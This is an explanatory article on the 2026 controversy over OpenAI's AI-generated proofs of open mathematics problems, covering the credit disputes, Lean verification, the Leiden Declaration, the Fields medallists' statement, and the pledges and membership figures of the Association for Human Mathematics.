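# The Association for Human Mathematics and Its October 2026 Statement on OpenAI's Mathematics Release

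## How AI companies came to publish solutions to open problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a membership body less than a month old, said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that it did not advance their subject, and urged them to stop working with the company. OpenAI had been announcing solutions to well-known problems since May. The mathematics in those earlier results is correct, and the dispute is about credit, publication and what mathematics is for.

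### Proofs and how they reach other mathematicians

A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted starting points to a conclusion, with no step missing. An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no published solution. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that somebody believes but cannot prove, and a mathematician can settle one by proving it or finding a counterexample. Besides solving such problems, mathematicians have to work out which questions are worth asking. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, quotes Lauren Williams of Harvard on the "misconception" that mathematicians just pull conjectures out of a box and try to prove them.

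New mathematical results usually spread slowly. The author posts a preprint, a version that anyone can read before a journal has judged it, and gives talks at which specialists ask about any step that looks weak. A journal then sends the paper to referees, anonymous experts who check the argument, which can take a year or much longer. Throughout, the people named on the paper are responsible for correcting its mistakes, explaining why the argument goes the way it does, and giving credit, on which jobs and prizes depend, to whoever had an idea first.

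Long proofs strain the system for checking them. Harald Helfgott, a researcher at France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed it only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026).

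### What a formal proof guarantees

The computer check in Helfgott's case was a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean, in steps small enough for a machine to verify every one. Writing formal proofs was tedious work for experts until AI changed that in the summer of 2026. Quanta Magazine reported that by early September, a swarm of AI agents at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, could formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and some 13 million lines of code.

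Lean shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning the language, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who types this into Lean for all "natural numbers" has written something false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would only reject a proof of it. An expert can spot this error in two lines, but other statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions, which an expert may have to spend a long time reading to know what the theorem is.

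A file may also contain gaps, which Lean programmers mark with the word "sorry", or extra axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as code designed to trick its user, and recommends checking them with a tool named comparator. A trusted person first writes the theorem without a proof. Comparator then tests whether the submitted file proves exactly that theorem using only the permitted axioms. It can also run several independently written checkers in case one has a bug.

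A proof that passes all this is about as certain as mathematics gets, but the check doesn't show whose idea it was or whether the idea had already appeared in print.

An *internal model* is an AI model that a company uses itself but has not made available to others. All the OpenAI results below came from internal models. Outsiders could check the proofs, but when OpenAI announced them, outsiders could not run the system that had found them or see how often it failed.

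### May 2026: the unit-distance conjecture

In October 2025, some OpenAI researchers claimed that the model GPT-5 had made mathematical breakthroughs, and they drew a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. GPT-5 had actually found solutions that were already in the literature.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a new result. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This exponent falls very slowly towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the largest possible number of pairs does too. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs,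 where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. It is still not known how fast the maximum grows. The best upper bound, of order n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

The method came, unexpectedly, from algebraic number theory. Erdős's construction can be understood through the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more elaborate number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length 1, and it used known theorems to show that suitable systems exist.

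OpenAI followed custom in some respects. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. But the authorship was unusual. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) pointed out that the paper's only author is "OpenAI", although one employee had run the model and two other people had verified the argument. In June, an OpenAI employee also guided ChatGPT to produce a complete Lean version of the proof.

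The first complaint about credit came with the announcement. The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that she recognized "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". She said the omission would be professional malpractice by a human who knew those earlier results. That condition is hard to check for a model, because it is trained on an enormous literature and it is hard to tell afterwards which results it drew on for a given step, so Wood wanted mathematicians to decide soon how to deal with the problem.

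### August 2026: ten results and the word "progress"

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, produced by an internal version of Astra, a model it was preparing for release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they ran to 249 pages and ranged from sphere packing to quantum complexity. Each had a Lean proof, with no steps marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the successful runs at roughly $2,000. The company took responsibility for correctness but credited the arguments to its system, writing that a claim of human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs arose. It also expressed respect for mathematicians worried about AI, who had issued a collective declaration in June.

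In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", a statement that soon caused trouble.

The soficity problem shows what was wrong with the release. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of its behaviour as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew whether a non-sofic group existed until Astra constructed one 27 years later. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned, and then read the proof as carefully as a colleague's. Fournier-Facio and others found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, one from 2016 and one from 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct,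 experts say* sets out the experts' case.

A reader would take OpenAI's sentence to mean that humans had been stuck, and they had not. The sentence could be defended only on a narrow reading, since neither paper had settled the "main result". Fournier-Facio said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the manuscript, but blamed a publicity machine that "wants to sound as impressive as possible", a distinction missing from the headline. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the new argument creative and elementary.

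Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made a more serious charge, about the proof itself. The sphere-packing result, on how tightly balls can fill spaces of very many dimensions, depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016 and that was presented in the manuscript as new, without credit. Miller spoke of research misconduct and of OpenAI acting "in a deliberate way". The missing credit is a serious fault, but it does not by itself show intent. OpenAI reworded its announcement, in effect conceding that the original was inaccurate, and promised small updates to the paper.

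The $2,000 figure drew criticism too. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, compared citing it to a lottery winner mentioning only the price of the winning ticket. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Barro accepted the results as correct but wanted to know about the failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote in a post, collected in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the company had tried other major problems without success.

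Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem on quantum games Astra had strengthened, was glad that the new proof started where the 2016 paper left off. Yuen thought that checking the calculations might take an afternoon but would not explain why anyone would have tried the approach. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the ten problems to the rival model Claude Fable and reported solving five of them within a day.

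### September 2026: Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included the question in its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official text gives four versions of the problem. Versions A and B require a proof that flows stay smooth, while C and D require a proof that they can break down and allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

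Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had opened the way to C and D. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains their technique. They stack infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with its own smooth force, so that the combined flow blows up. But the combined force was rough, so mathematicians still needed to build a similar stack whose combined force was smooth.

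Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on that gap in a private collaboration, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-August they proved blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and by 22 August they had checked the proof in Lean. They meant to spend weeks turning a nearly unreadable machine proof into a decent paper, but word got out. Buckmaster announced the results shortly before midnight on 7 September and apologized for one write-up, calling it "AI slop".

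About twelve hours later OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself, in versions C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Different groups of agents, which were copies of the model working in parallel, received different versions of the problem. After a success on the Euler equations, OpenAI moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. Formalizing it in Lean took another 17 hours. Company representatives said at a news conference covered by Live Science that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

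The theorem has held up. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 27 November 2026) gives a self-contained argument for the same result, in which the fluid starts from rest and the force stays smooth throughout.

How OpenAI came to its method is less clear. Buckmaster was suspicious, believing that almost nobody else was pursuing a smooth force and that a model would not arrive at that approach in a few days from the problem statement alone. The dates added to the suspicion, because OpenAI had sent its first prompt only after hearing of the pair's progress. The pair had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. Buckmaster made no accusation, and had not seen OpenAI's proof when writing about the matter.

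Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI mathematician who dealt with the pair, denied that their work had influenced the company's. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he told reporters that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI said in its write-up that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

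The similar method is weak evidence of a leak. The official problem includes the smooth-force versions, OpenAI says it tried all four versions, and the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were available to any agent with a cached copy of the internet. That would be enough to explain the resemblance, but it does not answer the question about training data, which OpenAI itself leaves open. Even by OpenAI's account, the pair's progress prompted the whole effort, through a rumour that misidentified the problem.

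The two sides also disagree about their calls on 6 September. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked him to remove Alpöge as an author and, when Buckmaster warned that he would go public, replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives Bubeck's account, in which they were discussing the authorship of a rewritten OpenAI proof. Bubeck says he had offered Buckmaster the lead on that proof, thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to sign OpenAI's work, and never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He apologized for the career remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Bubeck's account, but nobody independent has tested either version.

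Some of the credit is undisputed. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force and says it will not claim the Millennium Prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. TNW wrote that to address the remaining question, outsiders would need the agents' logs and would need to know which OpenAI products and plans the pair had used and whether the company could train on data from them.

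## Two declarations by mathematicians, June and September 2026

Mathematicians had begun to organize well before the Navier–Stokes announcement. In June, a working group published the Leiden Declaration, a detailed set of rules for using AI in mathematics. In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", a shorter and more urgent text opposing the race between AI companies to solve famous problems. Both texts accept that AI can be useful to mathematicians, and neither calls for a boycott.

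### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people from 10 countries met at the Lorentz Center, a conference centre at Leiden University in the Netherlands, to discuss how machines were changing mathematical research. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, then spent eight months on an 11-page text. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports that Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden and a member of the group, could not remember another writing process with so much debate "for such a short text".

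The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, appeared on 2 June, 13 days after OpenAI announced its unit-distance result. The group had started work long before that result, and its complaints also predated it. Portegies told Sloman that technology companies often keep key details private, in a field where almost anyone can read almost any modern paper for free. For instance, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its model AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

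The working group starts from five values. Proofs give certainty and show why something is true. Results have authors, who take the credit and answer for mistakes. Anyone with the training can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth and difficulty, and they decide for themselves which questions to pursue. The group then describes how AI threatens each of these values. For example, models often return other people's ideas without citing them, and companies announce results in press releases before specialists can evaluate them.

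The threat to mathematicians' choice of questions is less obvious. As companies put more money into mathematics, researchers may choose problems because AI can handle them, even where experts would judge other problems deeper. Michael Harris of Columbia University, another member of the group, gave a related reason for taking part. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), he described a worry that industry publicity distorts the public's idea of a subject "whose primary goal is to expand human understanding".

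Most of the rules are for mathematicians themselves. The Leiden Declaration makes eleven recommendations for individuals. Under these, authors should disclose the AI tools they used in a separate section of the paper. They alone remain responsible for its correctness and citations, and they should not credit an automated system. They should also actively search for the sources of an idea and, if they cannot attribute it satisfactorily, say so in the paper.

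The group wants mathematical societies and funders to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to support research laboratories independent of industry. It also wants societies to protect authors from having their work used as training data without consent. It wants governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing facilities. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", it advises them to consult experts before believing a press release.

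The group asked less of companies and admitted that mathematicians have no real role in corporate decisions. It asked that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet the same standards as everyone else and let employees speak openly about company policy, though no one can enforce any of this. When OpenAI credited its ten August proofs to its own system, it was honest about where the arguments came from but clearly broke the rule on authorship.

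The Leiden Declaration therefore objects to the conduct of companies and careless mathematicians, not to AI in mathematics as such. But the group also had an ethical worry that better citations would not remove. Because formal proofs need no human checker, companies can generate and check enormous numbers of problems and use the results to train general-purpose models. The group wrote that some of those models are sold for uses such as warfare and mass surveillance. A mathematician who helps build a library of formal proofs may be contributing to such uses unintentionally.

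The Leiden Declaration comes closer than the September text to asking people to withhold work. It says mathematicians should "if necessary withdraw from harmful work", enter only those partnerships that respect the declared values, and consider whether to use AI tools at all. It names no company and leaves each reader to decide what counts as harmful. Harris was blunter in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), describing "a competition to the death" between the main laboratories, which were using mathematics to attract investment.

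The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, called AI a fantastic research assistant in honest and competent hands, but thought this was a small part of what was going on. The rest, according to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, was "a total mess where science itself is under attack". Futurism put the number of signatories at over 150 when the declaration was new. Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* reported more than 1,500 in the second week of June, and by the autumn there were more than 4,400.

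### What Gowers doubted about the June text

Bachman wrote in *The Leiden Declaration* that the declaration essentially affirmed norms mathematicians had long held. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, was less sure that all of those norms should survive. He had attended the Leiden workshop and was glad that the declaration existed, but did not sign it.

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers agreed with most of the recommendations. His doubts were mainly about ownership. People had done a wonderful job of explaining the unit-distance proof, but nobody had credited a human with finding it, and Gowers thought that was right. He also thought the question of training data was more complicated than the recommendation suggested. Mathematicians post their papers online for anyone to read and are usually delighted when another mathematician learns from them, so anyone who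 objects to a machine doing the same has to explain why. The working group's worry about military uses would be one reason, and Gowers himself mentioned that mathematical skill might carry over to "much more dangerous reasoning ability".

Gowers's own main fear was for mathematical culture. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI could cause the same loss more slowly if people stopped putting in the years it takes to become an expert. To prevent this, Gowers would give most of the credit for an AI solution to whoever digests and explains it, and much less to whoever typed the prompt. He shared the working group's concern for human understanding, but suspected that defending the old rules of authorship was a poor way to protect it. He was not confident in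 his own remedy either, since a future model might explain mathematics better than any human.

### The Severe Misalignment statement

Opinion hardened over the summer. According to Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*, Max Weinreich, a specialist in algebraic dynamics, wrote a preprint arguing for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics. Others were more torn. On 30 August, Duminil-Copin (2026), a Fields medallist in Geneva, conceded in *Care for a little more AI?* that the best models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks. He thought it absurd to deny that AI would help with problems that have urgent applications, but he questioned whether the rest of mathematics needed a rapid proliferation of AI-generated proofs.

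Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, changed his public position the most. He had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI in the spring. On 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, he wrote with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement". In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett quotes him on companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

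Two days later Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published the Severe Misalignment statement. They won their medals between 1978 (Pierre Deligne) and 2026 (Yu Deng), and they include Duminil-Copin and Peter Scholze, who had also endorsed the Leiden Declaration. The text grew out of a week of discussion among the medallists. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that they had not had time to consult as widely as the Leiden group, but thought the situation was too urgent to wait. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, many more than had signed the Leiden Declaration, and nearly 8,000 had by 22 September, according to Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*.

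The medallists argued that famous problems had served as landmarks because nobody could solve one without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until in the best case it reached a textbook that students could follow. The medallists wrote that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". In their view, a company that treats problems as a benchmark can produce the solution without the understanding that normally came with it. They feared that solutions arriving faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

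The medallists gave two further reasons. The first was that rushed announcements leave no time to write a result up properly, isolate its new methods and cite earlier work. The August and September episodes support this complaint. The second was that ideas last only if people take them up and teach them, so AI's results depend on mathematicians who are willing to do that work. The medallists did not suggest that anyone should refuse to do it.

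The medallists' text contains no rules on disclosure, authorship or publication. They wrote that mathematics "will need to adapt", without saying how, and that mathematicians, companies and society must address the issues urgently.

Most of the criticism in the text is aimed at companies. The medallists called the push to use problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics", but accepted that AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study. Their reasoning also applies to individuals, although they did not draw that conclusion. If a solution without understanding is worth little, a professor who has a chatbot settle a question and publishes the answer unread has done on a small scale what the medallists held against OpenAI.

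### Is understanding the primary goal?

Gowers did not sign this text either. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that there was a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he had tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later made part of the school syllabus much easier to understand. But he rejected the ranking of goals. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while for others it is the reverse. Gowers thought the subject had benefited from having both, and did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He also disclosed that OpenAI had given him free and early access to models, but never money.

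Two other critics thought the medallists were describing an ideal that the profession had never lived up to. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most, but pointed out that universities hire people based on their publication lists. In Proofs and Prompts' blog post *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Doğan found it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently. Doğan thought the twenty-five Fields medallists had wasted a chance to press for a change in those rewards. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, went further in October, calling the talk of common understanding a "feel-good fairy-tale". Zibrowius argued that mathematicians had always valued being first, and that AI companies had merely taken that culture to its extreme.

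Zibrowius is right about the rewards, but they do not show that mathematicians cared only about priority. When a new proof nearly always brought new ideas, rewarding the first person to find the proof was a reasonable way to reward ideas. The medallists argue that this no longer works. Doğan's complaint is harder to answer, because if they are right, hiring committees and prize juries have to change what they reward, and the medallists made no proposal for that.

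Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, one of the companies concerned, questioned whether understanding is as fixed a standard as the medallists assume. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, runs to thousands of pages that no one can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested. Nguyen saw formally verified machine proofs as one more step in the same direction. He compared the loss of human problem-solving to the way GPS took over finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge. The comparison works for people who only need the answer, as navigators do, but the medallists hold that knowing why a theorem is true is most of the reason for proving it.

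Economists were sceptical too. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, recalled that people used to treasure discovering books on the library shelves near the one they had come for, an experience they lost when searching moved online. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, sympathized with the sense of loss but expected AI to bring enormous benefits in economics, many of which nobody can yet foresee. He objected to the medallists' claim that the people who control AI will largely determine whether it helps or harms mathematics, writing that there was "no actual argument for that proposition". The appeal to companies rests on that claim, because there is little point in asking a company to behave better if competition or the technology itself will decide the outcome.

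In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), András Juhász of Oxford suspected that self-interest had influenced recent statements, though he deliberately named none. He admitted that he feared for his own job, but thought many mathematicians were confusing that fear with the question of what research is for.

Martin Hairer, one of the 25, partly answered the complaint that the medallists had proposed nothing. He took their closing call for companies to address the issues as a commitment to talk to the companies, and thought it would be "rather hypocritical" to back out at the first opportunity. He therefore joined the advisory group that came out of OpenAI's response to the text, though he granted that the companies could ignore its advice.

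## The Association for Human Mathematics: founding, pledges and members

The Association for Human Mathematics, which had appeared earlier in September, asked its members to promise publicly not to work with the AI companies at all, whereas Hairer chose to talk to them. Members accept rules about their own conduct, though these are looser than some press reports suggested. People who sign the Leiden Declaration or the Severe Misalignment statement endorse a text but don't have to change how they work.

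### A founding without named founders

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced itself on 12 September in a five-paragraph post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog to which mathematicians submit pieces about AI. The blog also publishes other views, and had run "A somewhat optimistic view of AI in mathematics" that same week. The writers signed as the "AHM communications group" and named nobody. They said mathematicians at all career stages run the association collectively, but did not explain who started it or how the collective makes decisions. Its home page names no one either, and the October text on OpenAI, in the Association for Human Mathematics' *Statements* (2026), carries only the name of a Communications Working Group. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from such a text whether the whole membership approved it or a few people drafted it.

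The post was probably not a reply to the Severe Misalignment statement, which came out a day earlier. The blog received the announcement on 11 September, the same day that Tao (2026) made the medallists' text public. By then the association had a website, a set of pledges and plans for working groups, which is a lot to put together in a few hours.

The ideas had been around for at least a month. In August, Michael Harris wrote in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner about a number theory conference in Utah where students and senior colleagues were asking him, in effect, how to "join the resistance". An unnamed colleague wanted to find a way to promote critical views within the profession. Harris also pointed to Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, who had responded to OpenAI's non-sofic group by advising mathematicians not to work for AI companies, to refuse their gifts and partnerships,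 and to use language models for mathematics judiciously or not at all. The association's pledges are much like Chu's advice, but this does not show that Chu or Harris's colleague helped found the association.

Harris also noticed that people at the conference disagreed about AI. Some wanted total opposition and some a moratorium, while all four colleagues he had lunch with on 11 August paid for AI services and used them in their research. Yet he thought that almost everyone there hated the AI industry, whatever they felt about the technology. The association is strict about companies and lenient about tools, as any organization hoping to recruit all of these people would have to be.

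### What the association wants to protect

The communications group wrote in the announcement that the main goal was to protect mathematics and its practitioners "from the jaws of AI companies". On its home page, the Association for Human Mathematics objects more broadly to AI tools themselves, calling them "a fundamental threat to scientific practice and mathematical understanding", and unlike the medallists, it mentions no benefits.

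The association's main argument is that progress in mathematics needs human experts, and that people become experts by writing and thinking carefully. If machines both produce and digest mathematics, it argues, fewer people will do the work that makes them experts, and the subject will lose its foundations. Gowers had a similar fear, but he proposed rewarding people who explain what a machine has found. The association would rather mathematicians kept doing the writing themselves.

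It also accuses the industry of using mathematics to advertise its products "regardless of the consequences to our discipline". OpenAI's boast in August that the problems had seen no progress for a decade is good evidence of the advertising. The motive is more disputed. A commenter on Harris's post with experience of the leading laboratories said it was a misconception that the laboratories want to "solve math" as a marketing gimmick. The commenter recalled that mathematically trained people at Google tried problems on their own products for fun and at first got overexcited by the results. Both accounts may well be true, since a company can advertise with results that its staff pursued out of curiosity.

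The association's other reasons are that students are losing the chance to gain a deep understanding, that journals face an explosion of submissions written partly by AI, and that the AI industry does grave social, environmental and economic damage. Neither its home page nor the announcement gives figures for these claims. The association concludes from the wider damage that mathematicians should "strive not to be complicit", which is a reason to avoid the companies even if doing so changes nothing.

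### The pledge about companies

The exact membership terms in the Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* go further than the announcement's summary. The communications group wrote in that summary that members promise not to work "for" AI companies, but in *Members* they promise not to work "with" commercial AI companies by providing "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity".

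A salaried job at OpenAI would break either version of the pledge, but the change of preposition means that the longer one also excludes unpaid advice, which the nine mathematicians of the advisory group give. Tao's appearance in OpenAI's promotional video would count as publicity. The outside mathematicians who checked the unit-distance proof in May would probably have broken the pledge too, because they supplied OpenAI with labour and knowledge. The word "commercial" still leaves members free to join an AI project at a university. They may also study and simplify a proof that a company has already published, as Lei and Ren did with Navier–Stokes, as long as they do not work with the company on it.

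Members may still pay to use a chatbot. Doing so is not on the list of forbidden services, and the association would not need a separate, optional pledge against using AI in research if the required ones already ruled it out. But if a company trains its models on what its customers type, a member who pastes an unpublished argument into a chatbot is arguably providing mathematical knowledge. Buckmaster asked OpenAI about this possibility after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The drafters seem to have had deliberate collaboration in mind, but a strict member could reasonably take the pledge to cover this case as well.

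### The pledge about writing

Members also promise that the mathematical texts they publish will be "their own writing, as opposed to outputs of AI tools". The promise covers books, papers, lecture notes, teaching materials, reviews and referee reports.

The pledge restricts who writes the text but not where the ideas come from. A member may ask a model to look for a proof, work through what it returns and publish the argument in their own words. For example, Buckmaster's write-up on the Euler equations, which he called "AI slop", would have broken the pledge if a model had generated it, but a member could have published the same theorem after rewriting it themselves.

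The association draws the line at writing, even though most people would consider finding a proof a greater achievement than writing it down, because it believes that people develop expertise partly by writing. In August, a reader of Harris's newsletter had given a more instinctive reason. The reader wrote that if a colleague called Frank uses an argument that a model suggested, he has learned some new tricks, but if he publishes the model's prose, "Frank is gone, it's just an llm speaking through him". The reader admitted that this was only an emotional response, but was surprised by how strong it was.

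Unlike the Leiden Declaration, however, the pledge does not ask authors to disclose their use of AI. A member could get the central idea of a paper from a model, write it up personally and never mention the model, and would still be keeping the pledge. Readers would not know where the idea came from, and Wood and Miller had complained of the same lack of credit for ideas in OpenAI's papers.

Formal proofs are another unclear case. The association's list of texts does not include Lean files, but a Lean file written by a model is clearly the output of an AI tool. A member who posts a human-written paper with a machine-written Lean check of it could argue that the pledge covers the check or that it does not.

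### The AI-free caucus

The third pledge is optional. Members who take it join the AI-free caucus and "do not use AI models in a research capacity". The association says these members do work such as finding proofs, exploring examples and posing research questions without prompting AI tools.

One heavy user's habits show how much this adds. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), an associate professor at Université Paris Cité, describes asking models to find references, explain unfamiliar mathematics, write code, suggest approaches, search for counterexamples and attempt proofs. When an argument looks promising, Idrissi asks two or three other models to attack it and then reads it critically. A mathematician could do all of this and still keep the two required pledges, as long as they wrote the finished paper themselves. A member of the caucus would have to stop using models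 to suggest approaches, search for counterexamples and attempt proofs. It is less clear whether they could use models to find references. The general wording seems to exclude this, since looking for papers is part of research, but it is not obviously one of the "core mathematical activities" to which the association's examples belong.

Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma, a minor step towards a result, but not the main theorem. The association doesn't distinguish between the two either. Ordinary members may ask a model to prove lemmas and main theorems, while caucus members may not ask it to prove either.

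All members undertake to tell their collaborators about their commitments. This is sensible because many papers have several authors, and if one of them drafts a section with a chatbot, everyone's name goes on machine-written text. If a co-author finds the key step with a model, the wording of the caucus pledge still allows a caucus member to sign the paper, since the member has not prompted anything. Signing it may not be in the spirit of an AI-free caucus, however.

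The association has no checks or penalties alongside the pledges, and it could hardly detect what a member types in private. *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026), from the French news site Actu Alt Plus, points out that membership is a public signature and not a rule of any journal or university. Members are held to their word by a public list of their names, with a small square beside those in the caucus, and by co-authors who know what they promised.

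### Who has joined

The members' page limits membership to people in the mathematical research community at graduate level and above, which excludes undergraduates and most schoolteachers. The communications group wrote in the announcement that "Anyone is free to join", but this was on a blog for mathematicians, so they may have meant any mathematician. They particularly wanted people with "reservations or doubts" about how things were going, as well as journal editors with too many AI-generated submissions. Anyone with such doubts who advises an AI company would have to stop before joining.

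| Date in 2026 | Members | In the AI-free caucus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | 808 | 532 | 66% |
| 21 October | 1,008 | 654 | 65% |

The association therefore grew by 200 people, or a quarter, in 13 days. OpenAI's release of 6 October may not explain all of this growth, because the association updates its public list only about once a week and some of the 200 may have joined before the release. The caucus grew by 122, which is 61% of the net increase and slightly below its share of the earlier members.

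The association's thousand members are equal to about an eighth of the number of people who had signed the Severe Misalignment statement by 22 September. The comparison is a little unfair to the association, because joining can mean losing a consulting contract, while signing the statement requires no sacrifice. The figures also do not measure how many other mathematicians follow the same rules without joining, or how many would find the rules absurd.

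Some press reports misstated the pledges. 快科技's *全球千名顶尖数学家联手抵制人工智能* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reported that more than a thousand mathematicians had promised not to use generative AI in their research. The headline on the French site Developpez.com, *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, makes the same claim. On 21 October, 354 of the 1,008 members had made no such promise. The Chinese headline also called the members "top mathematicians", although the article mentions doctoral students.

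Little has been reported about why people joined. 快科技 attributes a few reasons to unnamed members. They regard mathematics as a craft that takes long practice, and the hard thinking as part of the reward. They do not want to switch off the part of the brain that does it, and they refuse to publish results they cannot fully understand and confirm for themselves. This refusal goes beyond the required pledges, under which members only have to write the text.

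### Working groups and public texts

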